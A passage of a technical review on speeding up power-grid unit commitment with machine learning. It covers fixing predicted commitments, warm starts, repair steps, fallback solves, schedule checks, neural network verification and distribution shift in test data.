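A problem can contain several conflicts, so the operator may have to repeat the process. Each round releases at least one fixed value, so the process must end, either with a feasible problem or with a conflict that involves no fixed values, which proves that the original problem was infeasible too. But a single round can be slow, because testing whether a smaller set still conflicts may mean solving another MILP.

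The operator can instead look for the fewest fixed values that have to change. Fritz and colleagues do this while tuning their thresholds, with a yes/no variable $\nu_{g,t}$ that is 1 if a fixed value may change:

$$\min \sum \nu_{g,t} \quad \text{such that} \quad u_{g,t} \le \nu_{g,t} \text{ if fixed off}, \qquad 1 - u_{g,t} \le \nu_{g,t} \text{ if fixed on}$$

The problem also includes all the original constraints and a limit on cost. Tuning happens in advance, so its speed matters little. After a failure on the day, this problem could take as long to solve as the full one because it has as many commitment variables. The operator also wouldn't know the best cost, which is needed to set the cost limit. Without that limit, the optimisation could just as well release B's value in hour 2 as in hour 3.

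### Letting the solver change a few predictions

Predict-and-search, a method for MILPs in general, allows for some wrong predictions from the start. *Constraint Matters* (2025) gives the rule as a single constraint. If $X_0$ is the set of variables predicted to be 0 and $X_1$ the set predicted to be 1, then

$$\sum_{i \in X_0} x_i + \sum_{i \in X_1} (1 - x_i) \le \Delta$$

The left side is the number of predicted values that the solver changes, and $\Delta$ is the maximum number it may change. Setting $\Delta$ to 0 gives ordinary fixing. *SHSP* (2026) describes the allowed region as a neighbourhood around the prediction. *ID-PaS+* (2025) applies the rule only to variables predicted to be 0. Pramita and O'Sullivan likewise fixed only "off" decisions, because also fixing "on" decisions had raised costs by an average of 1.6% in a pilot test.

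The 20 changes that Fritz and colleagues suggest for the Irish system would be enough to correct six generators whose predicted starts are each three hours late, but not seven. If the problem is still infeasible, every feasible schedule must differ from the prediction in more than 20 of the fixed values, and the operator can raise $\Delta$ and solve again. Once $\Delta$ equals the number of fixed values, the constraint has no effect and the solver solves the full problem.

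This flexibility slows the solver because the variables stay in the problem. There are more than $10^{50}$ ways to choose 20 changes among 2,900 values, although the constraints and the lower bound rule out most of them quickly.

### How much a warm start helps

A warm start can suggest values for only some of the variables. Xavier and colleagues tested how complete the suggested schedule should be, using nine European systems with 1,888 to 6,515 buses and up to 1,388 generators. For each system they solved 300 training cases and 50 test cases, varying generator costs by up to 5%, each bus's share of demand by up to 10% and peak demand by up to 7.5%.

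Their main method suggests a value for a commitment variable only if enough of the 50 most similar past cases agree on it. They compared this with giving the solver complete past schedules. Every version in the table also used predicted line limits. The baseline took 227 seconds on average.

| Warm start | Usable | Extra cost of the starting schedule | Mean time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
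| None | – | – | 80.4 s | 2.8 |
| Every value, by majority vote | 0% | – | 80.1 s | 2.8 |
| Values with 75% agreement | 47% | 0.08% | 73.0 s | 3.1 |
| Values with 90% agreement | 100% | 0.00% | 52.8 s | 4.3 |
| 5 complete past schedules | 92% | 0.22% | 64.5 s | 3.5 |
| 15 complete past schedules | 97% | 0.18% | 76.4 s | 3.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 0.00% | 46.1 s | 4.9 |

Majority voting produced a complete schedule every time, but none was feasible and the solver could not repair any of them. With 90% agreement, the solver filled in the missing values easily, and the result was optimal in every case. Giving the solver 15 past schedules instead of five made it slower, because processing each one takes time.

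Even a perfect warm start gives only a 4.9-fold speed-up, since the solver still has to prove that no schedule is much cheaper. In Pramita and O'Sullivan's tests on a version of the Irish system without hydro plants or storage, warm starts made the solver only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast, because it spent most of its time raising the lower bound on cost.

Their warm starts helped more when the solver ran out of time. They gave HiGHS, an open-source solver, one processor thread and 100 seconds for each of 100 cases. Without a warm start, it hit the time limit in 42 of them, and its schedules cost 2.37% more than the best known ones on average and 53.8% more in the worst case. They then started the solver from schedules produced by a policy that had first learned to imitate the solver's past decisions and then improved by trial and error. This cut the average excess to 0.07% and the worst to 2.9%.

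A simple rule that turns on the cheapest generators until they cover demand plus 10% did nearly as well, with an average of 0.10% and a worst case of 2.6%. A policy trained only by imitation did much worse, at 1.5% and 44.6%, because its schedules left a lot of demand unserved. For warm starts on this system, a simple rule that roughly meets demand is therefore worth trying before a neural network.

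### A speed-up of 4.3 with a guarantee, or 10.2 without

Xavier and colleagues achieved their 4.3-fold speed-up with predicted line limits and the 90% warm start. Their procedure adds back any violated limits, so the final optimality gap applies to the full problem.

The 10.2-fold speed-up came from replacing the warm start with fixing while keeping the line predictions. The solver's optimality gap then applies only to the reduced problem. Perfect predictions would have given a 61-fold speed-up with fixing and a 4.9-fold speed-up with a warm start.

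The results depended on which classifiers they trusted. They trained support vector machines to predict individual decisions and kept only those that performed well on held-back parts of the training data. They also tried looser filters:

| Filter | Feasible cases | Worst gap | Mean time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 100% | 0.08% | 22.2 s | 10.2 |
| Also predicts decisions that rarely vary | 100% | 0.17% | 20.0 s | 11.4 |
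| The same, with lower accuracy standards | 72.6% | 0.25% | 12.0 s | 18.8 |
| No accuracy test | 24.1% | 0.63% | 3.3 s | 67.9 |

With the recommended filter, the schedules for all 450 test cases stayed within the solver's 0.1% tolerance. This is good evidence that failures are rare, but at 95% confidence, the failure rate on similar cases could still be almost 0.7%.

They also tested conditions that differed from the training data. Generator costs were about 5% higher on average and peak demand 3% higher, with occasional outliers. The speed-up fell from 4.3 times to 3.6 times with the guarantee and from 10.2 times to 8.6 times without it. The worst gap with fixing was 0.13%, and only one of the nine systems had any schedules outside the tolerance. This was a mild test, because peak demand mostly stayed within the range covered in training and the lines and generators didn't change. Ramesh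 and Li varied demand more widely and found many infeasible cases.

### Repair first, then a warm start

Za'ter and colleagues combine repair, warm starts and fixing in a method that finished fourth in the EPRI competition. A transformer, a type of neural network that relates each hour to all the others, predicts the 72-hour schedule. Three repairs follow:

1. The first extends each unit's runs and stops to their minimum lengths. It then turns on the cheapest spare units in each hour until there is enough capacity and enough ability to ramp.
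2. The second turns off the most expensive units where capacity exceeds what is needed, without breaking minimum up times, and solves the dispatch to confirm that the schedule is feasible.
3. The third looks at the first and last few hours of each run. If the unit barely produces more than its minimum in those hours, the repair turns it off.

The solver then receives the repaired schedule as a warm start, with the most confident predictions fixed. Za'ter and colleagues tested different combinations of these stages on 500 cases and compared them with HiGHS on its own.

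| Stages used | Feasible cases | Median extra cost | Time, as share of full solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded predictions only | 31.6% | 0.40% | 0.03% |
| Repairs | 100% | 0.25% | 0.16% |
| Warm start | 77.6% | 0.20% | 5.80% |
| Warm start and fixing | 98.6% | 0.08% | 1.56% |
| Repairs and warm start | 100% | 0.20% | 5.34% |
| Repairs, warm start and fixing | 100% | 0.07% | 1.46% |

The complete method is about 68 times as fast as the full solve. Running only the repairs, without the final solve, is about nine times faster still, so the main benefit of the final solve is a cheaper schedule.

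The 77.6% for the warm start alone is odd, because a warm start can't remove feasible schedules. Za'ter and colleagues don't explain this figure. The solver may have reached a time limit before it found a schedule, which would also explain why fixing some values raised the share to 98.6%.

Their warm start is also far more effective than Pramita and O'Sullivan's. Combined with repairs, it is about 19 times as fast as the full solve. Much of the difference probably comes from the target gap, which was 0.25% in their tests and 0.1% in Pramita and O'Sullivan's. With the looser target, a good starting schedule may be close enough to the first lower bound for the solver to stop almost immediately.

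Za'ter and colleagues do not describe a fallback to solving the full problem, and none of the 500 cases needed one. However, they created their training data by altering the competition's cases and tested on cases from the same set, so some test cases may have closely resembled training cases. If the final solve failed, the operator could use the repaired schedule, which was feasible in all 500 cases and typically cost 0.25% more than the solver's.

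### Starting again, or running both at once

If nothing else works, the operator can discard the predictions and solve the full problem. It is then better to discard a bad warm start too, since the solver may spend time trying to repair it.

Solving the full problem alongside the reduced one avoids waiting for the reduced solve to fail. The full solve also provides a valid lower bound, as in the parallel computation of Sugishita and colleagues. But the two solves compete for processors and memory, which can slow both down.

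Grid operators have also explored parallel methods without machine learning. FERC's *HIPPO* (2019) describes a US government-funded project that used parallel and concurrent optimisation, aiming to solve the day-ahead problem at least ten times faster.

Slides from FERC (2020) on the same project show that operators were already fixing commitments to save time. They solved unit commitment, checked the schedule for overloaded lines, and repeated the solve only a limited number of times. They then fixed the commitments and recalculated only the dispatch, which was faster but suboptimal. The fixed values came from a solver instead of a classifier, but the operators also gave up some optimality for speed.

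### The expected time

Suppose the operator always tries the reduced problem first and solves the full problem whenever the reduced one is infeasible. If the reduced solve takes $T_r$ on average, the full solve takes $T_f$, and a share $q$ of the cases fails, the expected time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = T_r + q\,T_f$$

On the Irish system, Fritz and colleagues needed an average of 60.35 seconds for the full problem. Fixing every nearest-neighbour prediction takes 0.16 seconds but fails in 88.95% of cases, so

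$$0.16 + 0.8895 \times 60.35 \approx 53.8 \text{ seconds}$$

A method with a reported mean speed-up of 421 therefore reduces solving time by only about 11%. The table shows the same calculation for several of their rules.

| Rule | Failure rate | Reduced solve | Expected time with fallback | Worst gap, feasible cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, fix everything | 88.95% | 0.16 s | 53.8 s | 99.4% |
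| Nearest neighbours, 0.1 and 0.9 | 0% | 10.16 s | 10.2 s | 96.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, 10% tolerance | 1.33% | 1.28 s | 2.1 s | 74.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% tolerance | 0.19% | 4.70 s | 4.8 s | 6.6% |
| CatBoost, 0.1 and 0.9 | 4.00% | 1.08 s | 3.5 s | 92.7% |
| CatBoost, 10% tolerance | 5.33% | 1.08 s | 4.3 s | 5.4% |
| CatBoost, 1% tolerance | 1.90% | 1.50 s | 2.6 s | 3.7% |

With CatBoost, the reduced solve is faster at a 10% tolerance than at 1%, but the 10% tolerance is slower overall because it fails more often. A failure rate of 4% also limits the speed-up to 25 times, even if the reduced solve takes no time, because the average time can't fall below 4% of the full solve time.

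The rule with the lowest expected time in the table, 2.1 seconds, has a gap of 74% in its worst feasible schedule. A fallback that solves again only when the schedule is infeasible would accept that schedule. Solving again whenever the gap was large would also raise $q$, and therefore the expected time.

When fixing fails, the solver can fall back on Xavier and colleagues' guaranteed method instead of the full problem. That method takes 52.8 seconds on average, so fixing without an accuracy test and then falling back on it would take about 3.3 + 0.759 × 52.8 = 43 seconds. Of the two filtered rules that caused no failures, the looser takes only 20 seconds and the recommended one 22. Avoiding failures therefore saves more time here than speeding up the first attempt.

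### What the average leaves out

The formula assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, but Fritz and colleagues calculate times only from feasible cases, as Park and colleagues do for RACLearn. A solver may detect a simple conflict at once, but in other cases it has to search every branch to prove that no schedule exists. Wang and colleagues avoid some failed attempts by running a check beforehand.

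The formula also assumes that failed cases are no harder than average, but unusual conditions can make both the prediction and the full problem harder. If the full solve took 300 seconds on average in the 4% of cases where CatBoost fails, the expected time would rise from 3.5 to about 13 seconds. Park and colleagues also left out cases that the solver couldn't finish within an hour, so their results give little evidence about the hardest cases.

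Running the reduced and full problems in parallel saves little time on average. For CatBoost with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, it avoids a failed attempt of 1.08 seconds in 4% of cases, which saves about 0.04 seconds per case. It saves more when the operator would otherwise let the reduced solve run to a time limit before giving up on it. Pramita and O'Sullivan also found that a reduced problem can be slower to solve than the full one. For one of their policies, only 5% of the predictions were confident enough to fix, and with those decisions fixed the solver ran at about 0.6 times its normal speed.

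### Deadlines

Operators need a schedule by a deadline, so the slowest cases matter more to them than the average. MISO has shortened the time for clearing its day-ahead market from four hours to three, and it has to solve unit commitment several times in that period. Xavier and colleagues cite about 20 minutes for solving one large realistic case to a gap of 0.1%. According to Park and colleagues (2022), MISO has 40 minutes for the reliability run after the day-ahead market and 10 minutes for the run it repeats every 15 minutes.

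A time limit on the reduced solve has to leave enough time to run the full solve as a fallback. If the deadline is 40 minutes away and the full solve can take 20, the operator has to abandon the reduced solve after 20 minutes at most. With a 10-minute deadline, the full solve might not finish even if it started immediately. The hardest Irish case took almost 16 minutes to solve in full, so a fallback that averages 3.5 seconds could still miss that deadline.

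Suppose the prediction fails on 4% of days and the full solve is too slow on half of those. The operator would then miss the deadline on 2% of days, or about seven times a year. A solver that runs out of time can still return the best schedule it has found, and a good warm start makes that schedule much better. If the solver has found no schedule, the operator can use the repaired prediction instead.

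Solves can also be slow on the days when a good schedule matters most. In a winter emergency in January 2026, MISO's day-ahead models took longer to solve because they had become more complex, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026). Demand was also higher than forecast. A classifier trained on ordinary winters would probably be less reliable on such a day, so the operator would be more likely to need the full solve when it takes longest.

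## What does checking the final schedule prove?

Checking a finished schedule shows whether it works for one day's forecast, whatever method produced it, but not whether the next day's schedule will work. Verifying the predictor in advance instead means trying to prove a limit on the harm its predictions can do for every input in a stated range. Operators can check schedules every day, but researchers have completed exact verification only for problems much simpler than unit commitment.

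### Five checks on one schedule

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, because a schedule that fails early needs no further tests.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit rules | Broken minimum up or down times, impossible outputs, ramps that are too steep | Anything that involves several units |
| 2. Demand and reserve | Supply and demand that don't match, too little reserve | Shortages that the model allows at a price |
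| 3. Slack variables at zero | Unserved demand, surplus power and other priced violations | Limits that are not in the model |
| 4. Every line, before and after each possible failure | Overloads, including those on lines whose limits the operator dropped | Voltage problems and power lost in the lines |
| 5. Alternating-current (AC) power flow | Voltages outside their limits, losses, overloads that the linear model underestimates | Forecast errors, instability after a disturbance |

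A slack variable, such as unserved demand, measures how far a schedule breaks a soft constraint. Unserved demand counts towards the demand balance, so a schedule that leaves customers without power can pass the second check. This happens in the three-generator example when B is fixed off in hour 3.

The line check has to include the limits that the operator dropped. For a 2,000-bus network with N-1 security, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi put the number of constraints at about 23 million. If A supplies its customers over a 90 MW line, the $10,300 schedule passes the first three checks but fails the line check. The loop that restores violated limits relies on the same calculation.

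The result also depends on how much power a line may carry after another line fails. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi allow 50% more than the normal limit. In the library of test networks they used, the limit after a failure is the same as the normal limit, and almost none of the cases they compared would have had a solution under that limit.

The line check uses the same linear approximation as the scheduling model, which ignores losses and assumes constant voltages. Suppose demand in hour 3 is 140 MW and the operator has wrongly fixed B off. A and C produce exactly 140 MW, so the schedule passes the first four checks. But if the lines lose 2% of A's 100 MW, customers receive only 138 MW. A generator that is off also can't support nearby voltage, so switching off the wrong unit can cause low voltage even when total supply is sufficient.

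A failed AC calculation doesn't prove that the schedule is unworkable. The AC equations are nonconvex, and solvers often search only near a starting point, so they can miss a workable solution. Checking software can also be wrong, as Tang found with UnitCommitment.jl.

### What a solver's certificate covers

Wang and colleagues rely mainly on the solver to keep schedules valid. They use a large language model, GPT-4o, to choose which commitments to fix. It receives the demand for the next 24 hours and each generator's output limits, minimum up and down times and initial status. If past schedules are available, it also receives those from the days with the most similar demand. It gets no data on transmission lines, ramping or reserve. It returns a short list of units and hours to fix on or off, with a maximum number per hour. They instruct it to fix fewer units when uncertain.

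The solver then works on the original model with those values fixed. Fixing values adds constraints and removes none, so any schedule the solver returns satisfies the original constraints. This would be true even if the values were chosen at random instead of by the language model.

As with any restriction, the reduced problem may have no solution, and the solver proves optimality only within it. The guarantee also covers only the constraints in the model, and the model that Wang and colleagues present has no reserve requirement and no limits for the loss of a line.

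They therefore add optional checks before and after the solve. If the first check fails, the language model has to produce a new list. Taken literally, the published algorithm counts only the capacity of the generators left free, which would reject some correct choices. For example, if the operator fixes A on in hour 3, the check would count only the 100 MW that B and C can supply toward the 150 MW needed, and would fail even though A will be running. Elsewhere, they describe the check as a test of total capacity and ramping with the fixed values in place, which makes more sense.

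After the solve, the procedure can fix all the commitments and run a quick dispatch, or a linear or AC power flow, to check that the schedule meets reserve and line limits. If it finds a violation, it sends a summary to the language model, which proposes new values. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either check led to new values.

The tests used three standard systems and two larger versions of the 118-bus system, one with 20 extra generators and one with 30. The table shows speed-ups over the full solve. For comparison, the last column shows the results of fixing values taken from the most similar past days, without a language model.

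| Test system | Full solve | Language model with past schedules | Language model without them | Similar past days only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 5.9 s | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 73 buses | 1,149 s | 6.7 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 118 buses | 9.1 s | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 118 buses, 20 extra units | 46 s | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 118 buses, 30 extra units | 823 s | 7.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

With past schedules, the language model's choices raised costs by less than 0.3% on the 57-bus and 73-bus systems and by about 0.15% on the largest system. Without past schedules, the increase ranged from 0.27% to 2.18%. The language model's clearest advantage over copying similar days was on the 73-bus system. That result is hard to judge because Wang and colleagues give 1,149 seconds both as the time for a single day and as an average over test cases, which leaves the number of days unclear.

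They also varied demand on the 73-bus system. With random variations of 20% to 40%, the method cut average solving time by 94% to 98%, but costs rose by 3.0% to 3.8%. In a test of 365 consecutive days, every reduced solve finished within 300 seconds, while some full solves took more than 2,500 seconds. They give no cost figures for this test.

An operator using the method would not see these cost increases in the solver's reported gap.

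### A lower bound that reveals costly mistakes

In the three-generator example, the $11,200 schedule with B fixed off in hour 2 has a reported gap of zero, because the solver calculates the gap from the lower bound of the reduced problem. The schedule costs 8.7% more than the $10,300 optimum.

The operator can discover this without solving the full problem. It is enough to release the fixed values, let every yes/no variable take fractional values, and solve the resulting LP. Hours 1 to 3 then cost the same as in the best schedule. Only hour 4 changes:

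1. In hour 3, B has to produce 50 MW. Its maximum is 60 MW, so its on/off value must be at least 50/60, or 5/6.
2. B starts in hours 2 and 3, and its minimum up time keeps its value at 5/6 or more in hour 4.
3. B's minimum output in hour 4 is therefore 5/6 × 30 = 25 MW. A supplies the other 85 MW, and the hour costs $2,450 instead of $2,500.

The total is $10,250, and no real schedule can cost less. Measured against this bound, the gap of the $11,200 schedule is

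$$\frac{11{,}200 - 10{,}250}{11{,}200} \approx 8.5\%$$

The best schedule has a gap of 0.5%. An operator who accepts gaps of up to 1% would keep the $10,300 schedule and reject the $11,200 one.

A loose bound can make a good schedule fail the check. If the operator required a gap of 0.25%, even the best schedule would fail, and the solver would have to branch on the full problem to raise the bound. A weaker LP loosens the bound further. If the LP left out the minimum up time, B would need to produce only 10 MW in hour 4, the bound would fall to $10,100, and the best schedule's gap would rise to 1.9%.

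Leaving line limits out of the LP similarly keeps the bound valid but may make it less informative, so the operator doesn't need all 23 million constraints to compute a useful bound. But the LP must not include the fixed commitments, because they can raise the bound above the true optimum.

This choice of bound greatly affects published results. Fritz and colleagues found gaps above 90% with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 only because they used the full problem's bound. Measured against the bounds of their own reduced problems, the same schedules would have looked close to optimal.

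### Searching for the worst input

Tests on past cases can miss a harmful input that lies between them. Exact verification instead treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to find the value that does the most harm:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \text{violation}\big(x, f(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the range of inputs and $f$ is the trained neural network. Many networks consist only of weighted sums, which are linear, and units called ReLUs, which turn a number $z$ into $y = \max(0, z)$. If $z$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, one yes/no variable $b$ describes a ReLU exactly:

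$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le U b, \qquad y \le z - L(1-b)$$

These constraints force $y$ to be 0 when $b = 0$ and to equal $z$ when $b = 1$. The whole network then becomes part of a MILP, with one yes/no variable for each ReLU.

Suppose a network with a single ReLU decides whether B runs in hour 3. The ReLU computes $y = \max(0, d - 125)$, where $d is demand in megawatts. The network predicts "on" if $y$ is above 20, that is, when demand is above 145 MW. Tests at 130, 140 and 150 MW reveal no problem, because A and C can supply up to 140 MW without B, and the network predicts "on" at 150 MW.

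To verify the network for demand between 100 and 150 MW, the solver maximises the shortage $d - 140$ subject to the network predicting "off" ($y \le 20$). The ReLU bounds are $L = -25$ and $U = 25$. The worst input is 145 MW, which leaves 5 MW unserved. If the network's threshold for switching B on had been 140 MW or less, the search would have proved that no demand in the range causes a shortage.

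A solver that runs out of time still gives two useful bounds on how bad the outcome can be. It can be at least as bad as the result for the worst input found so far, but no worse than the solver's upper bound. On large problems, these bounds can be very far apart.

### What researchers have verified for power flow

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced these methods to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classified a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe, on systems with 9, 14 and 162 buses. The methods could determine which ranges of inputs a network classified as safe and search for small input changes that made it misclassify the state.

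*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) then verified neural networks that predict the lowest-cost generator outputs for a given demand. The problem is linear and covers dispatch at a single moment, with no on/off decisions. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table compares the largest violations in 100,000 solved cases with the largest that the solver found over the whole load range, averaged over five trained networks.

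| Test system | Generator limits, in the data | Generator limits, worst case | Line limits, in the data | Line limits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 4 MW | 24 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 buses | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

On the 118-bus system, the worst line overload was about 33 times as large as the largest overload in the data. Bounding the ReLUs and solving the mixed-integer linear programs took less than five minutes on average.

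To save time, Venzke and colleagues treated more than half of the ReLUs as always active or always inactive, because those had never changed status in the 100,000 cases. This weakens the proof, since an untested input could change the status of one of them, and the true worst case may therefore be higher than the table shows. An operator who fixes a commitment variable because it never varied in past schedules takes the same risk.

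The worst inputs were at the edges of the range, where the networks had the fewest nearby training examples. For three of the systems, Venzke and colleagues cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value by excluding eight percentage points at each end of the range. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range than it will be used on.

They also searched for the input with the greatest extra cost, which is harder because each predicted dispatch must be compared with an optimal one. On the 118-bus system, the worst case was 1.6%, compared with 0.2% in the data. The solver couldn't finish within three hours for the 162-bus or 300-bus system.

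Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, simplified this cost calculation. The earlier method added many constraints to make sure that the comparison decision was optimal. They require only that it be feasible:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X},\, y} \; c\big(x, f(x)\big) - c(x, y) \quad \text{such that } y \text{ is feasible for } x$$

The solver maximizes the difference, so it will choose the cheapest feasible $y$ anyway. With this formulation, verifying a 118-bus network took about a minute when total demand could vary by 20% in either direction. For a 300-bus network and a variation of 5%, it took just under three hours, compared with almost five for the older formulation.

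Neither formulation finished within six hours with 300 buses and a variation of 10%, or with 1,354 buses and any variation tested. On the 1,354-bus system with a variation of 20%, the worst extra cost found was about $0.6 million, but the proven limit was $236 million, which is too loose to give an operator more than slight reassurance.

AC power flow is harder still because its equations aren't linear. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output instead of solving a MILP, and splits the problem into smaller parts where these limits are too loose. Penalising worst-case violations during training reduced the proven limit on voltage violations in the largest system, which had 793 buses, from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05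 times the nominal voltage. On the 57-bus system, one of the paper's networks could not overload any line.

Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 0.35 may still be too high for practical use. They leave constraints that link different hours, such as ramping limits, to future work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark for AC power flow, in which verification tools must determine whether the worst violations stay within a tolerance.

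### Why commitment classifiers are harder to verify

No published study appears to have exactly verified a classifier that predicts unit commitments. The closest exact result for yes/no decisions is a test by Chen and colleagues on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A neural network scores the items, and a repair step packs them in order of score until the knapsack is full. The solver verified this method for 50 items when their values and the weight limit varied by up to 10%, and for 80 items when they varied by up to 5%. With wider ranges, it reached its six-hour time limit. The Irish system is a larger problem, with 3,672 commitment variables that are also linked from hour to hour.

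Size is only part of the difficulty. A knapsack prediction is complete after the repair, so its value is easy to calculate. The harm done by a wrong commitment depends on how well the operator can adjust the other generators. The verifier therefore has to find the input that causes the most unserved demand after the operator has done everything possible to reduce it:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \min_{\text{dispatch}} \; \text{unserved demand}$$

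If the classifier fixes every commitment, the inner problem is an LP. Every LP has a dual, a companion problem whose maximum equals the LP's minimum, so the verifier can turn the whole search into one maximisation. If the classifier fixes only the commitments it predicts confidently, the inner problem still contains yes/no decisions and has no such dual. Chen and colleagues note that no existing solver can handle two-level problems of this kind efficiently. Fixing only some values, the method operators are most likely to use, is therefore harder to verify than fixing all of them.

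*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the dual in a related problem. Its neural networks decide which transmission lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, and the operator then adjusts the generators to serve as much demand as possible. On systems with 14, 24 and 118 buses, a search for the input that leaves the most demand unserved took 1 to 31 seconds, even for neural networks with almost 10 million parameters. It found between 1.1 and 3.6 times as much unserved demand as the worst of 100 random inputs.

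This result shows that the outcome can be at least this bad, but it doesn't prove that nothing worse exists, because the search can stop at an input that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall. Some of the unserved demand is also by design, since the networks trade it off against fire risk. The random inputs are also a slightly weak comparison, because on the 118-bus system some of them switched off so many lines that the calculation failed, and Chevalier and colleagues replaced them.

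Training can also make infeasible predictions less likely. In *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) choose the prediction rule and a feasible schedule for each training case at the same time, rather than training the rule to copy the solver's schedules. The training can then settle on a slightly more expensive schedule if the rule can reproduce it more reliably. For each unit and hour, the rule calculates a weighted sum of the forecast data and turns the unit on if the sum is above 0.5.

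A more cautious version limits the probability of breaking a constraint, even if future conditions follow the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. In tests on unit commitment and staff scheduling, it reduced total cost by up to 76.5% compared with ordinary training when conditions changed, but it was more conservative than necessary when they didn't. The guarantee allows some inputs to cause a violation. It also applies to each constraint separately, so the chance that a schedule breaks at least one can be higher than the stated limit.

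## What changes when the method is used on a real grid?

On a real grid, some days are unlike any in the classifier's training data, and each day's schedule limits the next day's. Operators also get several chances to correct a mistake before it affects customers. Most published tests include none of these conditions, so a method may fail much more or less often in use than in tests.

### How researchers make test data

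Ramesh and Li start with a single daily demand profile for each test system. To create a case, they raise or lower the whole day's demand by up to 10% and vary demand at each bus by up to a further 4%. They keep only cases that have a feasible schedule. Each system gets 1,500 cases, which they describe as equivalent to three or four years of data. They shuffle the cases, then use 1,200 for training and 300 for testing.

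These 1,500 cases are essentially one day at 1,500 levels of demand, whereas three or four real years would include different seasons, weekends, plant failures and changes in fuel prices. On a large system, the random changes at individual buses mostly cancel out, so total demand depends mainly on the change applied to the whole day. If these whole-day changes are spread evenly over the 20-point range, neighbouring training cases are about 0.017 percentage points apart, and nearly every test case has a training case with almost the same total demand.

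Park and colleagues set RACLearn a harder test by training it on one month and testing it on the next. Its predictions were less accurate from October to March, and shuffling the data across months would have partly hidden this. But the grid network never changes, and the generators' offers are synthetic. The data contain about 9,000 day-ahead cases per month, although a real month has only about 30 day-ahead runs, so most cases must be variations on the same days, about 300 for each. A month's 1,000 test cases cover at most 31 days of weather.

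Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) also split their data by date in *Accelerating transmission-constrained unit commitment via a data-driven learning framework*, training on January 2018 to June 2020 and testing on the rest of 2020. This is closer to how an operator would use a classifier than a random split is, because a random split can put variations of the same day in both sets.

Fritz and colleagues and Za'ter and colleagues both use Irish data that assume perfect forecasts of demand, wind and sun. A real schedule depends on forecasts that are partly wrong, so it needs some room for adjustment even if every on/off prediction matches the solver's choice.

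### Why the worst days are missing

Because Ramesh and Li's model has no load shedding, they discard any day when the grid can't serve all demand. Park and colleagues discard cases that the solver can't finish within an hour. Both filters make training easier, but they remove days when an operator would still need a schedule.

Days that only just pass the filter are also risky. When nearly every generator has to run, few schedules are feasible, and fixing a single on/off decision incorrectly can rule out all of them. Varying an ordinary day by 10% may produce few such cases, which would leave the classifier with few examples to learn from and make its errors on them unlikely to show up in testing.

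Suppose 2% of days are stressed, and fixing fails on 20% of those days and 0.2% of ordinary days. The overall failure rate is then about 0.6%, or about two failures a year. A test without stressed days would show a rate of 0.2% and miss the failures most likely to leave customers without power.

Pourahmadi and colleagues measured the effect of higher demand on a system with three generators. Together the generators can produce 1.15 units of power, and the two cheaper ones can produce 0.75. Demand exceeds 0.75 in only a few peak hours of the training data, so a rule trained to copy the solver almost never turns on the third generator. On 30 test days like the training days, this rule left 0.28 units of energy demand unserved. On 30 days with higher demand, it left 4.85 units, about 17 times as much.

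The more cautious rule, which allows for changed conditions, left only 0.59 units unserved on the high-demand days and cut the total cost on those days from $11,023 to $8,726. But on ordinary days it raised the cost from $5,093 to $6,709, because it often ran the third generator unnecessarily. At these prices, the cautious rule is cheaper overall only if more than about 41% of days have high demand. If unserved energy cost ten times as much, it would be cheaper even on ordinary days.

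Collecting more of the same data does not solve the problem. When demand rose in a staff scheduling test by Pourahmadi and colleagues, the copying rule performed just as badly with 500 training cases as with 50.

### Changes to expect

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use, can come from many sources.

| Change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A generator or line is out of service | The classifier predicts that a broken unit is on, or drops a limit that now matters |
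| New plants, batteries or large customers | Past schedules show how to run a different system |
| Fuel prices | The cheapest units are no longer the same ones |
| Extreme weather | Demand, wind and available fuel fall outside the training range |
| Market rules | Past schedules met different requirements |

Several of these changes are already happening in the United States. FERC's *Docket No. AD10-12-017* (2026), the programme of a July 2026 conference on grid software, describes storage as the fastest-growing resource on the American grid in 2025. It also mentions rapidly growing demand from data centres and winter limits on gas supply that can restrict generators in New England. A gas plant that appears available in the training data may have no fuel on a very cold day.

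FERC now requires line ratings that depend on air temperature, because a line can carry less power when it is hot. A line classifier trained with constant ratings was given no examples of a rating falling on a hot afternoon. The New York operator, NYISO, is studying reserve requirements that vary with grid conditions, and MISO's higher price for unserved demand also changes which schedules are best.

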